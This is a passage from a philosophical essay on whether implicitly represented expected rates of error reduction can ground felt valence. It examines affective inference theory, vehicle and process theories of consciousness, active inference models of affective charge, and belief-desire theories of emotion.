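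This reply makes the question less stark, but the more readily a brain can use the rate, the more machinery it needs, which weakens the claim that the estimate requires no extra machinery. Defenders would also have to say how explicit an estimate must be to be part of conscious experience. They can't equate the degree of explicitness with the strength of the feeling, because a brain might have ready access to a rate of +1 and poor access to a rate of +4, and the theory implies that +4 feels better.

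Some philosophers question whether the states in such models represent anything. Nico Orlandi argues that the priors in Bayesian theories of vision are built-in biases rather than representations. People tend to see a disc that is lighter at the top as a bump, and the same disc turned upside down as a dent, as if their visual systems assumed that light comes from above. On Orlandi's view, the visual system only needs to be wired to respond this way and doesn't have to represent that assumption.

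If estimates of precision were biases of this kind, the expected rate would follow from states that are not representations either. The example also shows how something implicit can affect experience without being part of it. The assumption about light helps explain why the person sees a bump, but she doesn't see the assumption. Likewise, the expected rate might help explain why the pianist feels encouraged without being what she feels.

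Nicholas Shea's account is more promising for defenders. He holds that we are justified in ascribing content to a system's internal states when that content helps explain how the system succeeds or fails at its tasks. If the expected rate explained why people persist at some activities and give up others, we would have reason to take it seriously. But Shea looks for internal components that carry the content, so his account gives more support to an expected rate that has a physical carrier than to one that doesn't.

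### Consciousness as explicit representation

O'Brien and Opie (1999), in *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*, make the objection much stronger by identifying conscious experience with explicit representation in the brain. On their account, a network of neurons represents something explicitly when it settles into a stable pattern, with its neurons firing together at constant rates. Each pattern has one content and is something other networks can respond to. The pattern is the experience, not its cause. The brain stores the rest of its information in the strengths of the connections between neurons, which shape every pattern the network settles into but are not conscious.

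O'Brien and Opie use a classification of information that Dennett published in 1982. Here is how it applies to the greenhouse filter:

| How the system has the information | What this takes | Example in the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly | A physical structure with that content, and a mechanism that reads it | Its present uncertainty, P |
| Potentially explicitly | The ability to produce such a structure | Its next uncertainty, P′, before it calculates it |
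| Tacitly | Basic operations with the information built into them | How to combine P with the noise and drift |
| By implication only | Explicit information from which it follows logically | The expected fall, P − P′ |

Dennett uses "implicit" only for the last row. The expected fall belongs there as long as the filter can't subtract. O'Brien and Opie think information in that row has no place in a science of the mind, because logical consequences have no effects unless a mechanism derives them.

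If a brain could derive the expected rate but hadn't yet done so, its information about the rate would be potentially explicit. In an ordinary computer, such information has no effect until the machine makes it explicit. O'Brien and Opie argue that neural networks are different, because the connections that would let a network produce a pattern also govern how it responds to every input. Potentially explicit information can therefore influence what a network does at any time. The expected rate would then affect the pianist's behaviour, but on their theory it would still be unconscious.

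The full objection is that a person consciously experiences only what her brain represents explicitly. If the expected rate only follows from estimates of precision, her brain doesn't represent it explicitly, so she can't experience it, however accurately it predicts what she feels.

Replacing O'Brien and Opie's theory with one of its main rivals doesn't help to show that an implicit estimate can be conscious. They call their account a vehicle theory because it says that consciousness depends on what representations are, and they contrast it with process theories, which say that it depends on what representations do. One process theory is the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, on which a representation becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. But a brain can't broadcast an estimate unless some state carries it, so the implicit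 expected rate doesn't meet this theory's condition for consciousness either.

O'Brien and Opie's critics mostly attack the claim that being explicit is enough to make a representation conscious. Schröder (1999), in *What has consciousness to do with explicit representations and stable activation vectors?*, points to successful theories of cognition that posit explicit but unconscious representations. *Neural activation, information, and phenomenal consciousness* (1999) argues similarly that unconscious representations can be well formed and causally active. But the objection to the expected rate needs only the converse claim, that a state has to be explicit to be conscious, and these examples don't challenge it.

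### Feelings that seem to come from nowhere

Some experiments seem to show people using information they aren't conscious of. In one by Anthony Marcel (1983), which O'Brien and Opie discuss, participants briefly saw a word and then a pattern that masked it. Marcel shortened the interval between the two until participants had trouble telling whether there had been a word. He then showed them two more words and asked which was closer to the first in meaning or appearance. They did better than chance even when the interval was 5 to 10 milliseconds below their threshold. Some said they had felt silly judging a word they hadn't seen, and had picked whatever felt right.

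O'Brien and Opie doubt that participants were always unaware of the words, because a participant might occasionally glimpse a word shown so close to the threshold. If Marcel was right, a feeling of rightness, a metacognitive feeling much like the pianist's encouragement, would have come from information the participants weren't aware of. But this still wouldn't support the claim that the implicit expected rate can ground a feeling, because the participants' brains probably represented the unseen word explicitly.

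Experiments on artificial grammars come closer to what defenders need. Arthur Reber (1967) had participants memorise strings of letters that followed rules he hadn't told them about. They could then sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical better than chance, although they couldn't state the rules. One might conclude that rules they weren't conscious of were guiding their judgments.

In 1984, Donelson Dulany and colleagues asked participants to mark the parts of each string that made it seem right or wrong. Participants marked small groups of letters, and the imperfect rules of thumb they reported were enough to account for their judgments without any knowledge, conscious or unconscious, of the full grammar. Similarly, the pianist's brain may register a few partial signs of progress, such as a smoother start to the bar, instead of the expected rate, and represent each sign explicitly.

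### An estimate that never competes

Predictive processing also leads to the same objection. Hohwy holds that conscious experience follows whichever hypothesis wins the competition to explain the input. If so, an estimate that never enters that competition can't be part of conscious experience.

Suppose the pianist's brain is comparing two hypotheses. The first is that her playing is about to become steadier, which gives the expected fall of 1 from the earlier example. The second is that her playing will stay as it is, which gives an expected fall of 0. But both hypotheses are about her playing, not about how fast her errors will fall.

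A defender could say that when a hypothesis wins, its consequences become conscious too, including the expected fall of 1 if "steadier" wins. But people don't generally experience everything that follows from a winning hypothesis. When someone sees a face, it follows that the number of eyes in front of her is prime, but this isn't part of what she sees.

The proposal also makes her feelings too insensitive to how sure her brain is. If they followed only the winning hypothesis, she would be just as encouraged when "steadier" had a 51% probability as when it had a 99% probability, since the expected fall on that hypothesis is 1 either way. It seems more natural for her to feel the average, which is 0.51 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. But then the losing hypothesis also affects how she feels, and something has to combine the two hypotheses.

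Her brain could avoid these problems by forming a hypothesis about the rate itself, such as "my errors are about to fall". Fernández Velasco and Loev allow that some creatures may have such explicit beliefs. The expected rate could then compete and win, but it would no longer be implicit.

### Does anything read the estimate?

Defenders of the implicit rate face a dilemma. If another process in the brain reads the estimate, there must be something to read, which suggests that the estimate is explicit. If no process reads it, it is hard to see how it could affect a feeling.

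Fernández Velasco and Loev's account of fear seems to require that some process reads the expected rate. When the hiker meets a bear, her brain infers that the bear is changing her expected rate. A process has to register a change before it can look for the cause. The brain could instead look for whatever is changing its precision estimates, but the precision of the coming error alone doesn't indicate whether errors will fall or rise, and so whether the bear is good news or bad.

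On the other side of the dilemma, suppose nothing in the pianist's brain responds to the expected rate, yet she still says that she feels encouraged and tries the bar again. Other brain states would then cause her to do both, and her statement would be true only because those states happened to vary with the rate.

A possible way out is that the estimate works without being read. It might set the gain on some signals, as a volume knob affects what people hear without being one of the sounds. Or it might make the pianist readier to continue. The learning rate can't do this job alone, because it leaves the sign of the expected rate open. But we can rewrite the expected fall as a balance of two influences:

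P − P′ = K(P + Q) − Q

Here K is the learning rate and Q is the drift. The next reading should remove K(P + Q) of uncertainty, and drift will add Q. For the filter with P = 4, Q = 1 and a noise variance of 2, the reading removes 3.57 and the drift adds 1, so the error should fall by 2.57. With P = 1 and Q = 4, the reading again removes 3.57, but the drift adds 4, so the error should rise by 0.43.

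A brain could strike this balance physically, using two signals. One would excite the circuits for trying the bar again, in proportion to the uncertainty the next attempt should remove, and the other would inhibit them in proportion to the drift. The circuits would then become more active when her errors were likely to fall and less active when they were likely to rise, without a separate process having to calculate the rate first.

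Whether the expected rate is still implicit depends on what the circuits' activity affects. If the activity only moves her hands, we could compare it to a stretched rubber band, but then it has too few effects to be her encouragement. A feeling usually also influences what she tells her friend, what she remembers about the session and whether she practises tomorrow. If the same activity influences all of these, it is a distinct state that varies with the expected rate and that many processes can read, so it is explicit by the definition used here.

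Identifying a feeling with readiness to act also has a simpler problem. A heavy smoker may be strongly drawn to a cigarette that he finds unpleasant. *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (Campero, 2024) describes theories that separate wanting from liking, and notes evidence that the two depend on dissociable brain circuits in rats. If wanting can occur without liking, a process that makes the pianist readier to continue need not make her feel good.

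On O'Brien and Opie's account, gains could still affect what a person experiences, because anything that changes how a network responds can change which stable pattern it settles into. The implicit estimate could then help cause the pianist's feeling of encouragement, but the feeling itself would be the stable pattern.

### Why this value and not another?

Even if people can feel implicit values, a system implies indefinitely many of them, so a theory of valence has to explain why people feel the one for how fast error should fall. The filter also implies useless quantities, such as the cube of its learning rate. Even among useful quantities, there are several reasonable ways to measure how fast error should fall, and they give different results.

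In one state of the filter, A, the uncertainty is 4, the drift is 1 and the noise is 2. In another state, B, the uncertainty is 2, the drift is 0 and the noise is 0.5.

| Value implied by the filter | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Expected squared error | 7 | 2.5 |
| Expected fall in squared error | 2.57 | 1.60 |
| Fall over the next two readings | 2.90 | 1.78 |
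| Fall as a share of the present squared error | 37% | 64% |
| Fall in the square root of the expected squared error | 0.54 | 0.63 |

A would feel better than B if valence followed the fall in squared error, but B would feel better than A if valence followed the proportional fall, or the fall in degrees instead of squared degrees. All of these measures are positive in both states, so both states would be pleasant whichever one we used. But under the theory, the size of the rate also determines how pleasant a state is, and "the expected rate" isn't a single quantity until someone chooses a scale and a period of time.

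If the brain represented one of these quantities explicitly, researchers could identify it by examining the brain's representations. But when the rate is implicit, all of these quantities follow from the same variances, so the brain's estimates alone give no reason to choose one over the others.

A defender could appeal to function, as Shea does, and choose the quantity that best explains what people do. For example, if people always preferred a large proportional fall in error to a large absolute one, this would favour the proportional measure. This method is sensible, but it works only if the brain is sensitive to the chosen quantity, so the defender still has to explain what reads it.

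Requiring explicit representation narrows down what people could feel, but it doesn't fully explain what they do feel either. Brains represent many things explicitly that people don't seem to feel, so someone who thinks valence is an explicit variable still has to explain why people feel that variable and not others.

### Would a thermometer feel good?

The greenhouse filter implies an expected rate, yet few people would say it has feelings. Its expected error is high at startup and falls quickly over the first few readings. Satellite navigation devices use similar filters to estimate their position. If an implicit expected rate were enough for a feeling, these devices might feel slight pleasure each time they started up.

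Not every adaptive algorithm has this problem. Some learning algorithms adjust their step size using a running estimate of how much their recent corrections have varied. This estimate describes the present or past and doesn't by itself imply whether errors will fall. But any system that forecasts the variance of its own errors, as a Kalman filter does, implies a rate of change with a definite sign.

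Campero includes affective inference theory among candidate indicators of conscious valenced experience for assessing artificial systems, but warns that the listed conditions differ in whether their proponents consider them necessary, sufficient or merely important. The difference matters for an implicit expected rate because even a greenhouse filter could meet the condition, and if the condition were sufficient, that filter would have conscious valenced experience.

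O'Brien and Opie's theory implies that a filter running on a chip has no experiences. They argue that a computer simulating a neural network contains numbers that describe a pattern of activity, but not the pattern itself, just as a simulated hurricane isn't a hurricane. But defenders of the implicit rate can't simply adopt this argument, because it depends on identifying experience with explicit patterns in real networks.

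The more natural reply is that the expected rate is necessary for a feeling but not sufficient. Affective inference theory is about brains, which have many other properties, so it doesn't imply that a thermometer has feelings. Whether this reply helps depends on what else a system needs. Requiring the system to be a living animal, for example, would exclude the thermometer, but it wouldn't explain why an animal feels its expected rate and not its learning rate, since it has both.

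The further condition might instead be that the animal attends to the estimate, or that its brain makes the estimate available to memory, speech and choice. This would explain why the animal feels the expected rate and not the learning rate. But a brain can make an estimate available in this way only if one of its states carries that estimate, so any rate that meets the condition is explicit. Defenders of the view that implicit estimates can be felt therefore need a condition that picks out the expected rate without requiring such a state.

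### Feeling a relation between two estimates

Something a system represents only implicitly may sometimes be part of conscious experience. When someone looks at red, orange and blue patches, the red looks more like the orange than like the blue. Her brain may not need a separate state to represent this similarity, if its representations of red and orange are more alike than its representations of red and blue. O'Brien and Opie's theory seems to allow this. According to *Neural activation, information, and phenomenal consciousness*, they analyse how the space of possible neural patterns mirrors the structure of experience. A relation between explicit states could then be part of experience without having a state of its own.

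The expected rate is also a relation, the difference between the error a system expects now and the error it expects next. If the pianist were conscious of both expected errors, the difference might be part of her experience the way the similarity of red and orange is. She may well have some sense of how shaky bar 12 is and of how it will go next time. Her encouragement could consist in the contrast between the two.

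But this works for colours because the person sees all three patches. If she saw only one, its similarity to a colour she had never experienced would not be part of what she saw. Likewise, the pianist could feel the expected rate in this way only if she felt the two estimates it relates. Fernández Velasco and Loev do not assume that she does, because they treat these estimates of precision as sub-personal. A sceptic could also say that seeing the similarity of two colours requires comparing them, and that the comparison produces its own explicit state.

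## Do predictive models of feeling need a separate variable for valence?

If a brain has to compare two estimates before a person can feel the difference between them, it may store the result in a separate state. Some computational models of emotion based on active inference include such a state. Active inference is a version of predictive processing in which an agent plans by assuming that it will get what it prefers and inferring which course of action is most likely to lead there.

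The simplest of these models supply valence to the agent as an input. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2019 simulation by Ryan Smith and others. The simulated agents observed their own arousal, valence, behaviour and situation, and learned over hundreds of trials which combinations went with which emotion. Agents whose early trials were mostly sad were later worse at recognising emotions, even after they had encountered other emotions. The simulation may help explain how people learn to tell sadness from fear, but it doesn't explain where valence comes from.

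In *Deeply Felt Affect*, Hesp, Smith and colleagues (2021) try to explain valence by modelling an agent that infers its own valence from how well its planning is working.

### Affective charge

The agent scores each policy, such as walking to the end of a corridor and turning left, by its expected free energy, G, where lower is better. G is lower for policies that the agent expects to bring outcomes it prefers, observations that leave little doubt about the state of the world, or new information about how the world works.

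The agent converts these scores into probabilities, and a precision, γ, controls how strongly the probabilities favour the best policy. Suppose turning left has a G of 1 and turning right has a G of 3. The agent gives left a probability of 0.73 when γ is 0.5, 0.88 when γ is 1, and 0.98 when γ is 2. Hesp and colleagues call the expected value of this precision "subjective fitness", because it is the agent's estimate of how good its model of action is.

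The agent then observes something and checks how well it fits what each policy led it to expect. This shifts the probabilities, and the affective charge measures whether they have shifted towards better or worse policies:

affective charge = −(π − π₀) · G

Here π₀ lists the policies' probabilities before the observation and π lists them afterwards. To calculate the charge, we multiply each policy's change in probability by its G, add up the results and reverse the sign. The table continues the made-up example with γ set to 1. In the first and last rows, the observation fits one policy better than the other by one unit of free energy.

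| The observation fits | Probability of left before | Probability of left after | Affective charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left better | 0.88 | 0.95 | +0.14 |
| Both equally | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Right better | 0.88 | 0.73 | −0.30 |

A positive charge raises the agent's precision, γ, and a negative charge lowers it. In a simplified one-step version, the agent subtracts the charge from 1/γ, so a charge of +0.14 raises γ from 1 to 1.17 and a charge of −0.30 lowers it to 0.77.

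The charge indicates whether a surprise is good or bad for the agent. The observations in the first and last rows both change the agent's beliefs, but only the one in the first row improves its prospects. According to Whyte and colleagues, earlier research had linked this kind of signal to short bursts of dopamine.

The charge compares the agent's prospects before and after an observation, and is zero when the observation favours no policy over another. It is therefore more like the gap between the actual and expected rates of progress, which Carver and Scheier used to explain feelings, than like either rate alone.

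### A state that carries confidence forward

The model has a second level, which infers whether the agent is in a positive or negative valence state. This level takes the charge as an observation, much as the first level takes in sights and sounds. The inferred valence state then sets the precision that the first level expects, so the agent starts its next task confident in its plans after a run of positive charges and doubtful of them after a run of negative ones.

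Hesp and colleagues tested the agent in a simulated T-maze, a corridor that branches left and right. The agent had to learn which context it was in, and then the context reversed. High confidence is then a handicap. If the better outcome has moved to the right, an agent with the scores above and a γ of 2 will still give left a probability of 0.98, while one with a γ of 0.5 is much more likely to try the right.

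According to Whyte and colleagues, letting the valence state set the expected precision improved the agent's performance in this task. They add that low precision makes the agent choose more evenly among its options, which is sensible when its plans are unreliable, and gives learned habits more influence.

The charge already adjusts precision without a second level, so the valence state's contribution is memory. An agent that began every trial with the same default confidence would have to lose its overconfidence again each time, whereas an agent with a valence state can adjust in advance. But an agent could also carry its latest γ into the next trial without a separate state for valence, and researchers would have to test against such an agent to show that the separate state is needed. An agent that infers its valence might still do better, because it can treat one bad trial as a fluke.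 Joffily and Coricelli's simulated gambler adapted to changing odds without such a state, but it didn't have to plan.

### What is implicit in the model

The valence state is explicit by the definition used here because it is a distinct variable that the first level reads. The precision γ is also explicit, since the agent uses it to weigh every policy.

The charge is explicit in this model because the second level takes it as input. In an agent with only the first level, it could be implicit. A brain might revise its precision through some physical process, and the difference between the old and new precision would then determine the charge, even if no state represented it.

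The model also implies something like the expected rate. To score a policy, the agent adds up its expected free energy over several future steps. Suppose one policy has a G of 3 at the next step and 1 at the step after, and another has 1 and then 3. The first gets better and the second gets worse, but both add up to 4, so the agent ranks them as equal. The direction of change follows from numbers that the agent has, yet it makes no difference to the agent's choice between these policies. (Expected free energy also includes preferences and information gain, so its change is not exactly the rate at which prediction error should fall.)

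### Is the feeling the charge or the state?

If people can feel an implicit estimate, the charge is this model's natural candidate, because any agent that revises its precision in this way produces a charge without needing to store it. But the charge arises only after an observation and measures how much the observation has changed the agent's prospects. Fernández Velasco and Loev hold that people can feel only predictions, so they can't identify the feeling with the charge.

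The valence state suits them better, because the agent infers it as it infers anything else about the world. But it is also a separate variable, which affective inference theory was supposed to make unnecessary. With this model, we can keep the claim that only predictions are conscious or the claim that valence needs no variable of its own, but not both. We can't avoid the choice by identifying the feeling with γ, because precision is always positive and so has no natural zero point to separate good feelings from bad ones.

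The charge and the state also fit different feelings. Suppose the pianist's brain gives a positive valence state a 90% probability just before she breaks down at bar 12, and the breakdown produces a negative charge. If negative charges have a 30% probability when things are going well and a 70% probability when they are going badly, the probability of a positive state drops only to 79%. She remains encouraged if her feeling follows the state, but feels bad if it follows the charge. Her encouragement is evidence that it follows the state, though she could also feel a brief sting at the wrong notes and be hopeful about the piece as a whole.

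The original charge does not handle anticipation well because it requires an observation. In *Sophisticated Affective Inference*, Hesp, Tschantz and colleagues (2020) built an agent whose affective state also depends on how it thinks possible future outcomes would change its later beliefs, so it can respond to an outcome it has only imagined. This brings the approach closer to affective inference theory but requires more computation, because the agent has to simulate its own future beliefs.

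Hesp and colleagues make modest claims about experience, despite the title of their 2021 paper. They present the model as a link between affect, action and implicit metacognition, in which the agent evaluates its own beliefs without deliberate judgment. They claim that the model is plausible on its face and potentially useful, and leave it to later research to fit it to behaviour and brain activity.

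### Models that tie awareness to precision

Other active inference models are about awareness itself, and some require the system to model its own precision explicitly. Sandved-Smith and colleagues developed one of these in 2021 by extending Hesp's architecture. Whyte and colleagues explain that it represents how a meditator's attention drifts and how she notices and brings it back.

The model has three levels. The lowest infers what is causing the sounds it receives. The precision of those sounds depends on the second level, which represents whether the agent is focused or distracted. The agent prefers to be focused, and can redirect its attention only once it has inferred that it is distracted. The third level represents meta-awareness, which determines how precisely the agent can tell which attentional state it is in.

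In the simulation, the agent heard a series of tones with an occasional odd one. It spent longer distracted when its meta-awareness was low, and it noticed its distraction only when an odd tone produced a large prediction error.

An agent of this kind can be distracted without representing that it is. If feelings work the same way, the pianist's brain could expect her errors to fall before any state represents that expectation. But a person lost in a daydream is conscious of the daydream even though she hasn't noticed that her attention has wandered. The model therefore gives a reason to think that noticing a feeling requires an explicit variable, but leaves open whether having the feeling does too.

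In *A Beautiful Loop*, Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria (2025) go further and propose that a conscious system has another model that controls precision across all its levels at once. In their account, awareness arises when the system's model of the world comes to include its own capacity to know, which they call "epistemic depth". *Awareness of being*, a 2026 article on mindfulness, suggests that attending to one's current mode of thinking may help produce this depth, but describes the connection as speculative.

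If Laukkonen and colleagues are right, the precision estimates scattered through the brain are not enough for awareness, because each could be available to its own circuit without any model covering them all. A global model could combine the noise registered in one circuit with the drift registered in another, making the expected rate available. But it would then represent the estimates explicitly. It also wouldn't explain valence by itself, because a person can know something very clearly without finding it pleasant or unpleasant.

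*Consciousness in active inference* (2021) connects awareness with valence more directly. It argues that consciousness rests on "subjective valuation", which means estimating the precision of the action model, the quantity behind subjective fitness. The system does this over many timescales, from correcting a single movement to forming a general sense of how much control it can expect to have. If this is correct, estimating precision is already part of what makes a system conscious, which may appeal to defenders of implicit estimates. But the theory requires a self-model with many levels, and a system that infers how much control it can expect has a state for that expectation.

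The fact that encouragement doesn't feel like an estimate is no evidence that the underlying estimate is implicit. *‘Seeing the Dark’* (Limanowski and Friston, 2018) discusses the distinction between transparent and opaque mental states. A state is transparent if the person seems to be in direct contact with what it represents, and opaque if she can recognise it as a representation. The paper connects opacity with expected precision and with the capacity for introspective attention. The pianist's brain could represent her prospects explicitly and transparently, so that bar 12 simply seems within her reach.

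### The minimal theory of consciousness in active inference

Whyte and colleagues ask what the existing active inference models of perception, emotion and self-awareness have in common. They identify three commitments:

1. All behaviour, conscious or not, serves to reduce free energy and expected free energy.
2. The contents of consciousness correspond to what the system infers about the state of the world, the body or the brain. Experience can't change unless these inferences change, although an inference can change without any change in experience.
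3. An inference is conscious if it is stable enough over time, and precise enough, to be able to inform a choice between alternative policies.

The third commitment requires only that the inference be able to inform a choice. A person can be conscious of a red cup without acting on it, as long as her brain could use the inference to decide, for example, whether to say she sees one.

In Hesp's model, the agent infers its own valence state, so that state could be part of conscious experience if it is precise and stable enough. The agent uses the charge and γ to revise and weigh its beliefs, but they are not inferred states, so on the second commitment they can change an experience only by changing what the agent infers.

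The implicit expected rate fares worse. When the greenhouse filter assumes more drift, its expected rate can change from positive to negative while its estimate of the current temperature and the uncertainty of that estimate stay the same. If experience changes only when inferred states change, no feeling could track the expected rate here.

If the brain infers the drift instead of just assuming it, however, a change in the drift is a change in an inferred state, and a feeling could change along with it. The second commitment requires only that some inference changes whenever the feeling does, not that each feeling has its own variable. This is weaker than O'Brien and Opie's requirement of explicit representation.

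Whyte and colleagues also leave open whether the precision of an inference affects how an experience feels. If it does, a person's confidence in her beliefs about the music and her hands might affect how her experience feels without a separate belief about how well she is doing. This is probably the best way to defend implicit estimates within the minimal theory, but it gives them only limited support, because the brain's confidence in its current inferences doesn't determine whether its errors will fall or rise.

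The third commitment is another obstacle. To be precise enough to inform a choice, the expected rate would have to be a hypothesis with its own probability, which would make it explicit.

How far we can rely on the theory depends on where these commitments come from. Whyte and colleagues say that the first two follow, in some sense, from the mathematics of active inference, but that the third is an inference to the best explanation. They apply it to humans and animals with similar brains, and remain agnostic about very different systems. The models they draw on treat the beliefs that drive a subject's reports as the best match for the contents of her consciousness, so the resulting theory unsurprisingly favours reportable states. If some feelings are conscious but can't be reported, as Fernández Velasco and Loev believe, the theory may exclude them because of how Whyte and colleagues arrived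 at it.

### Valence from errors about oneself

Some recent models derive valence from a person's predictions about herself. *Feeling our place in the world*, a 2024 account of self-esteem, connects valence with the accuracy of these predictions. Accurate predictions may feel good because they show that a person can act in ways that suit her goals. But accuracy alone can't be enough for positive valence, because a depressed man may correctly predict that he will stay in bed all day and take no pleasure in being right.

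Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Valence Computation as Higher-order Inference via Conceptual Self-Processing*, give a formula that also takes account of the past. Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Hyperscanning of Affect under Active Inference*, adapt it to people who are interacting with each other:

V = α × PE × SR + β × V_past

PE is the error in a person's prediction about herself, and SR is how relevant the situation is to her view of herself. V_past is the valence she retrieves from similar occasions, and α and β are weights.

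Suppose α is 1, β is 0.5 and the pianist has mildly good memories of similar occasions, with a V_past of 0.2. If she plays for her teacher and does much worse than she expected, PE might be −0.8 and SR 0.9, which gives a valence of −0.62. If she plays just as badly in a party game that means little to her, SR might be 0.1, and the valence is +0.02. The formula explains why the same failure can hurt on one occasion and hardly matter on another.

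This works only if PE can be negative. Jiang and Luo describe it as the distance between the self a person predicted and the self she finds, and a distance can't be negative. With a PE of +0.8, the lesson would have a valence of +0.82, so the worst failure would feel the best. Jiang and Luo say that a close match may produce pride and a discrepancy may produce guilt or shame, but their formula gives this result only if α is negative or the error has a direction. Even with a negative α, a perfect match would add nothing to the valence, so it would produce no pride. Affective charge avoids the problem because its sign depends on whether the person's prospects have improved.

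In both versions of the formula, the system calculates valence as an explicit variable. Jiang and Luo describe three stages of processing. The brain first reacts quickly to bodily and sensory signals, then interprets the situation, and finally relates the situation to a model of the self. They think people feel valence only at the third stage. They also think this stage requires no new kind of mechanism, because the brain uses similar higher-order inferences to monitor perception.

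Hinrichs and colleagues describe two ways that affect can influence action. Implicit affect can adjust the precision of beliefs about policies without the person being aware of it. Explicit affect can be a consciously accessible feeling from which she learns how she stands towards someone. "Implicit" therefore means unconscious here, and it refers to a signal that the system calculates and uses. This does not support the idea that a person can feel a value for which her brain has no variable.

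They also propose tracking emotional ruptures between two people through changes in the network of connections between their brain signals, but they report no simulation or data. Until someone tests the formula, its main contribution is the observation that models of planning can leave out how much a failure matters to the person.

### What a simulation can establish

A simulation can show that a variable is useful. If the maze agent copes better with a reversal when it has a valence state, that suggests why brains might have evolved something similar. A simulation can also show that a mechanism is sufficient for a kind of behaviour, since the program contains nothing else that could produce it.

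But a sufficient mechanism may not be the one people have. Whyte and colleagues describe a simulated emotional working memory task in which an agent had to identify two emotional states and compare them. Even in this fairly simple model, at least seven mechanisms could reduce emotional awareness. In one, the agent had a strong prior expectation of unusual bodily states, so it mistook sadness for sickness and panic for a heart attack. Someone who saw only the agent's mistakes couldn't tell which mechanism was responsible.

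The maze simulation also cannot show that the agent feels its valence state, because every number would have been the same if Hesp and colleagues had named the variable "confidence in plans". The name is appropriate if the variable behaves as valence does in people, but that has to be tested in people.

Models of vision show how this might be done. Whyte and Smith built a model in which a visible stimulus produces a brain response like the P3b, a late electrical signal that often accompanies reports of seeing something. The model predicted a smaller response when people correctly expected the stimulus, and an independent experiment confirmed this. Whyte and colleagues later altered the model so that reporting a stimulus required holding it in working memory. When the simulated subject didn't have to report, the late response disappeared, although the model's belief about the stimulus was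 still strong enough to support a report. The model separates the belief from the brain activity involved in reporting it, but still assumes that the belief corresponds to what the person sees.

In a similar test of valence, people would rate how they felt while making choices in a task. Researchers could fit Hesp's model to those choices, calculate each person's affective charge and inferred valence state from moment to moment, and see which of the two the ratings followed.

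## Must there be a belief or a higher-order thought before there is a feeling?

The valence state in Hesp's model is explicit, but it isn't a belief in the everyday sense, because nobody holds it or could give reasons for it. Some theories require more than an explicit state, and their two requirements are easy to confuse. The first is that a person must believe something about whatever she feels good or bad about. The pianist, for example, would have to believe that she is about to get bar 12 right. The second is that she must represent her own state, so that something in her registers that she is encouraged. Neither requirement implies the other, because she could believe that she is about to get the bar right without representing how she feels about it, and she could represent herself as cheerful without believing anything about the bar.

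### Emotions as judgements

The philosophers Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum are the best-known defenders of the view that a feeling requires a belief. Both identify emotions with judgements about what matters to us. In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), Nussbaum describes her grief at her mother's death as the judgement that someone of great importance to her life was gone for good.

The case for this view is that emotions respond to reasons as judgements do. Suppose a man is angry because he thinks a colleague stole his idea. If he learns that she had it first, his anger is no longer justified and usually fades, whereas a headache would continue whatever he learned. Judgements also distinguish emotions that feel alike in the body. Shame and anger may both make his face hot, but only shame involves the thought that he is at fault.

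If emotions are judgements, an implicit expected rate can't be an emotion, because it is sub-personal and a judgement is something a person makes. At most, it could dispose the person to judge one way or another. But the pianist can't say what she expects, so it is unclear what she has judged. Nussbaum doesn't think judgements have to be in words, and could credit her with an unspoken one. We would then need a way to tell an unspoken judgement from a sub-personal estimate. One test is whether the state changes when the person gets evidence against it. If the pianist listened to recordings of the whole week, heard no improvement and stopped feeling encouraged, that would suggest a judgement.

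Judging that something is good also doesn't seem to be enough for feeling good about it. In *Emotional Experience in the Computational Belief–Desire Theory of Emotion*, Reisenzein (2009) gives the example of Mary, who learns that the politician Schroiber has become chancellor. She may believe that this is good for her, but on Reisenzein's view she won't be happy about it unless she also wanted it.

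### Believing that a desire is satisfied

Other philosophers explain pleasure by combining belief with desire. In Wayne Davis's 1982 theory, a person enjoys an experience when it causes her to believe that she is getting what she wants. For Heathwood, pleasure is the subjective satisfaction of a desire, which means that a person wants something and believes she has it. The belief can be false, so a fan can be pleased by a mistaken report that her team has won.

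This approach is attractive mainly because it explains what different pleasures have in common. A hot bath, an ovation and a crossword puzzle hardly feel alike, but a person can want each one while experiencing it. On these theories, too, an implicit expected rate isn't enough for pleasure, because it is neither a desire nor a belief that a desire is satisfied.

But someone can have the desire and the belief without the pleasure. Suppose a depressed woman in a bar wants to keep watching a game, so she asks the bartender not to change the channel, and he leaves it on. She knows she has what she wants, but she feels nothing. Affective inference theory may explain this, since an expected rate close to zero would leave her feeling neither good nor bad. It doesn't explain why depression so often feels bad instead of neutral, unless a depressed person's expected rate is sometimes zero and sometimes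 negative.

*Pleasure and Desire* objects to explaining pleasure in terms of desire, because desires are directed at what we don't yet have or at how things might have been. It isn't clear what it would be to desire something we know we already have. The pleasure also can't be a desire for the present state to continue, since someone who has just finished a tedious job is pleased but doesn't want to go on finishing it. The article instead explains desire in terms of pleasure, so that to desire something is to represent it with pleasure built in. On this account, we can't use desire to explain what pleasure is.

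### Beliefs go in and a signal comes out

Reisenzein accepts that emotions depend on beliefs and desires but denies that they consist of them. His theory starts from definitions like these, where p is some state of affairs, such as Schroiber's victory:

| Emotion | What Mary wants | What she believed before | What she believes now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | p | Anything | Certainly p |
| Unhappiness | Not p | Anything | Certainly p |
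| Hope | p | Anything | Possibly p |
| Fear | Not p | Anything | Possibly p |
| Surprise | Anything | Not p | Certainly p |
| Disappointment | p | p | Certainly not p |
| Relief | p | Not p | Certainly p |

(As printed, Reisenzein's definition of relief has Mary wanting not-p, which would make her relieved to learn that something unwelcome had happened. The table corrects this.)

Fear becomes more intense as the strength of the aversion, multiplied by the subjective probability, increases. If Mary's aversion to a defeat is 10 and she thinks defeat is 20% likely, the product is 2. If a new poll raises her estimate to 60%, the product is 6 and she is more afraid. This account explains feelings of anticipation better than the utility theory of Pattisapu and colleagues, according to which someone waiting for bad news feels neither good nor bad.

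Wanting p and coming to believe p isn't enough for a feeling, because something in Mary's brain also has to detect that the two match. She might reason, "I wanted this, I now believe it has happened, so one of my desires has come true." Reisenzein finds this implausible, partly because of how children develop. (A toddler who is happy to get a biscuit presumably doesn't think about her own desires.) He proposes instead that the brain has evolved two hardwired comparators, one that checks every new belief against existing beliefs and one that checks it against desires. Both work automatically, before the person is conscious of the result.

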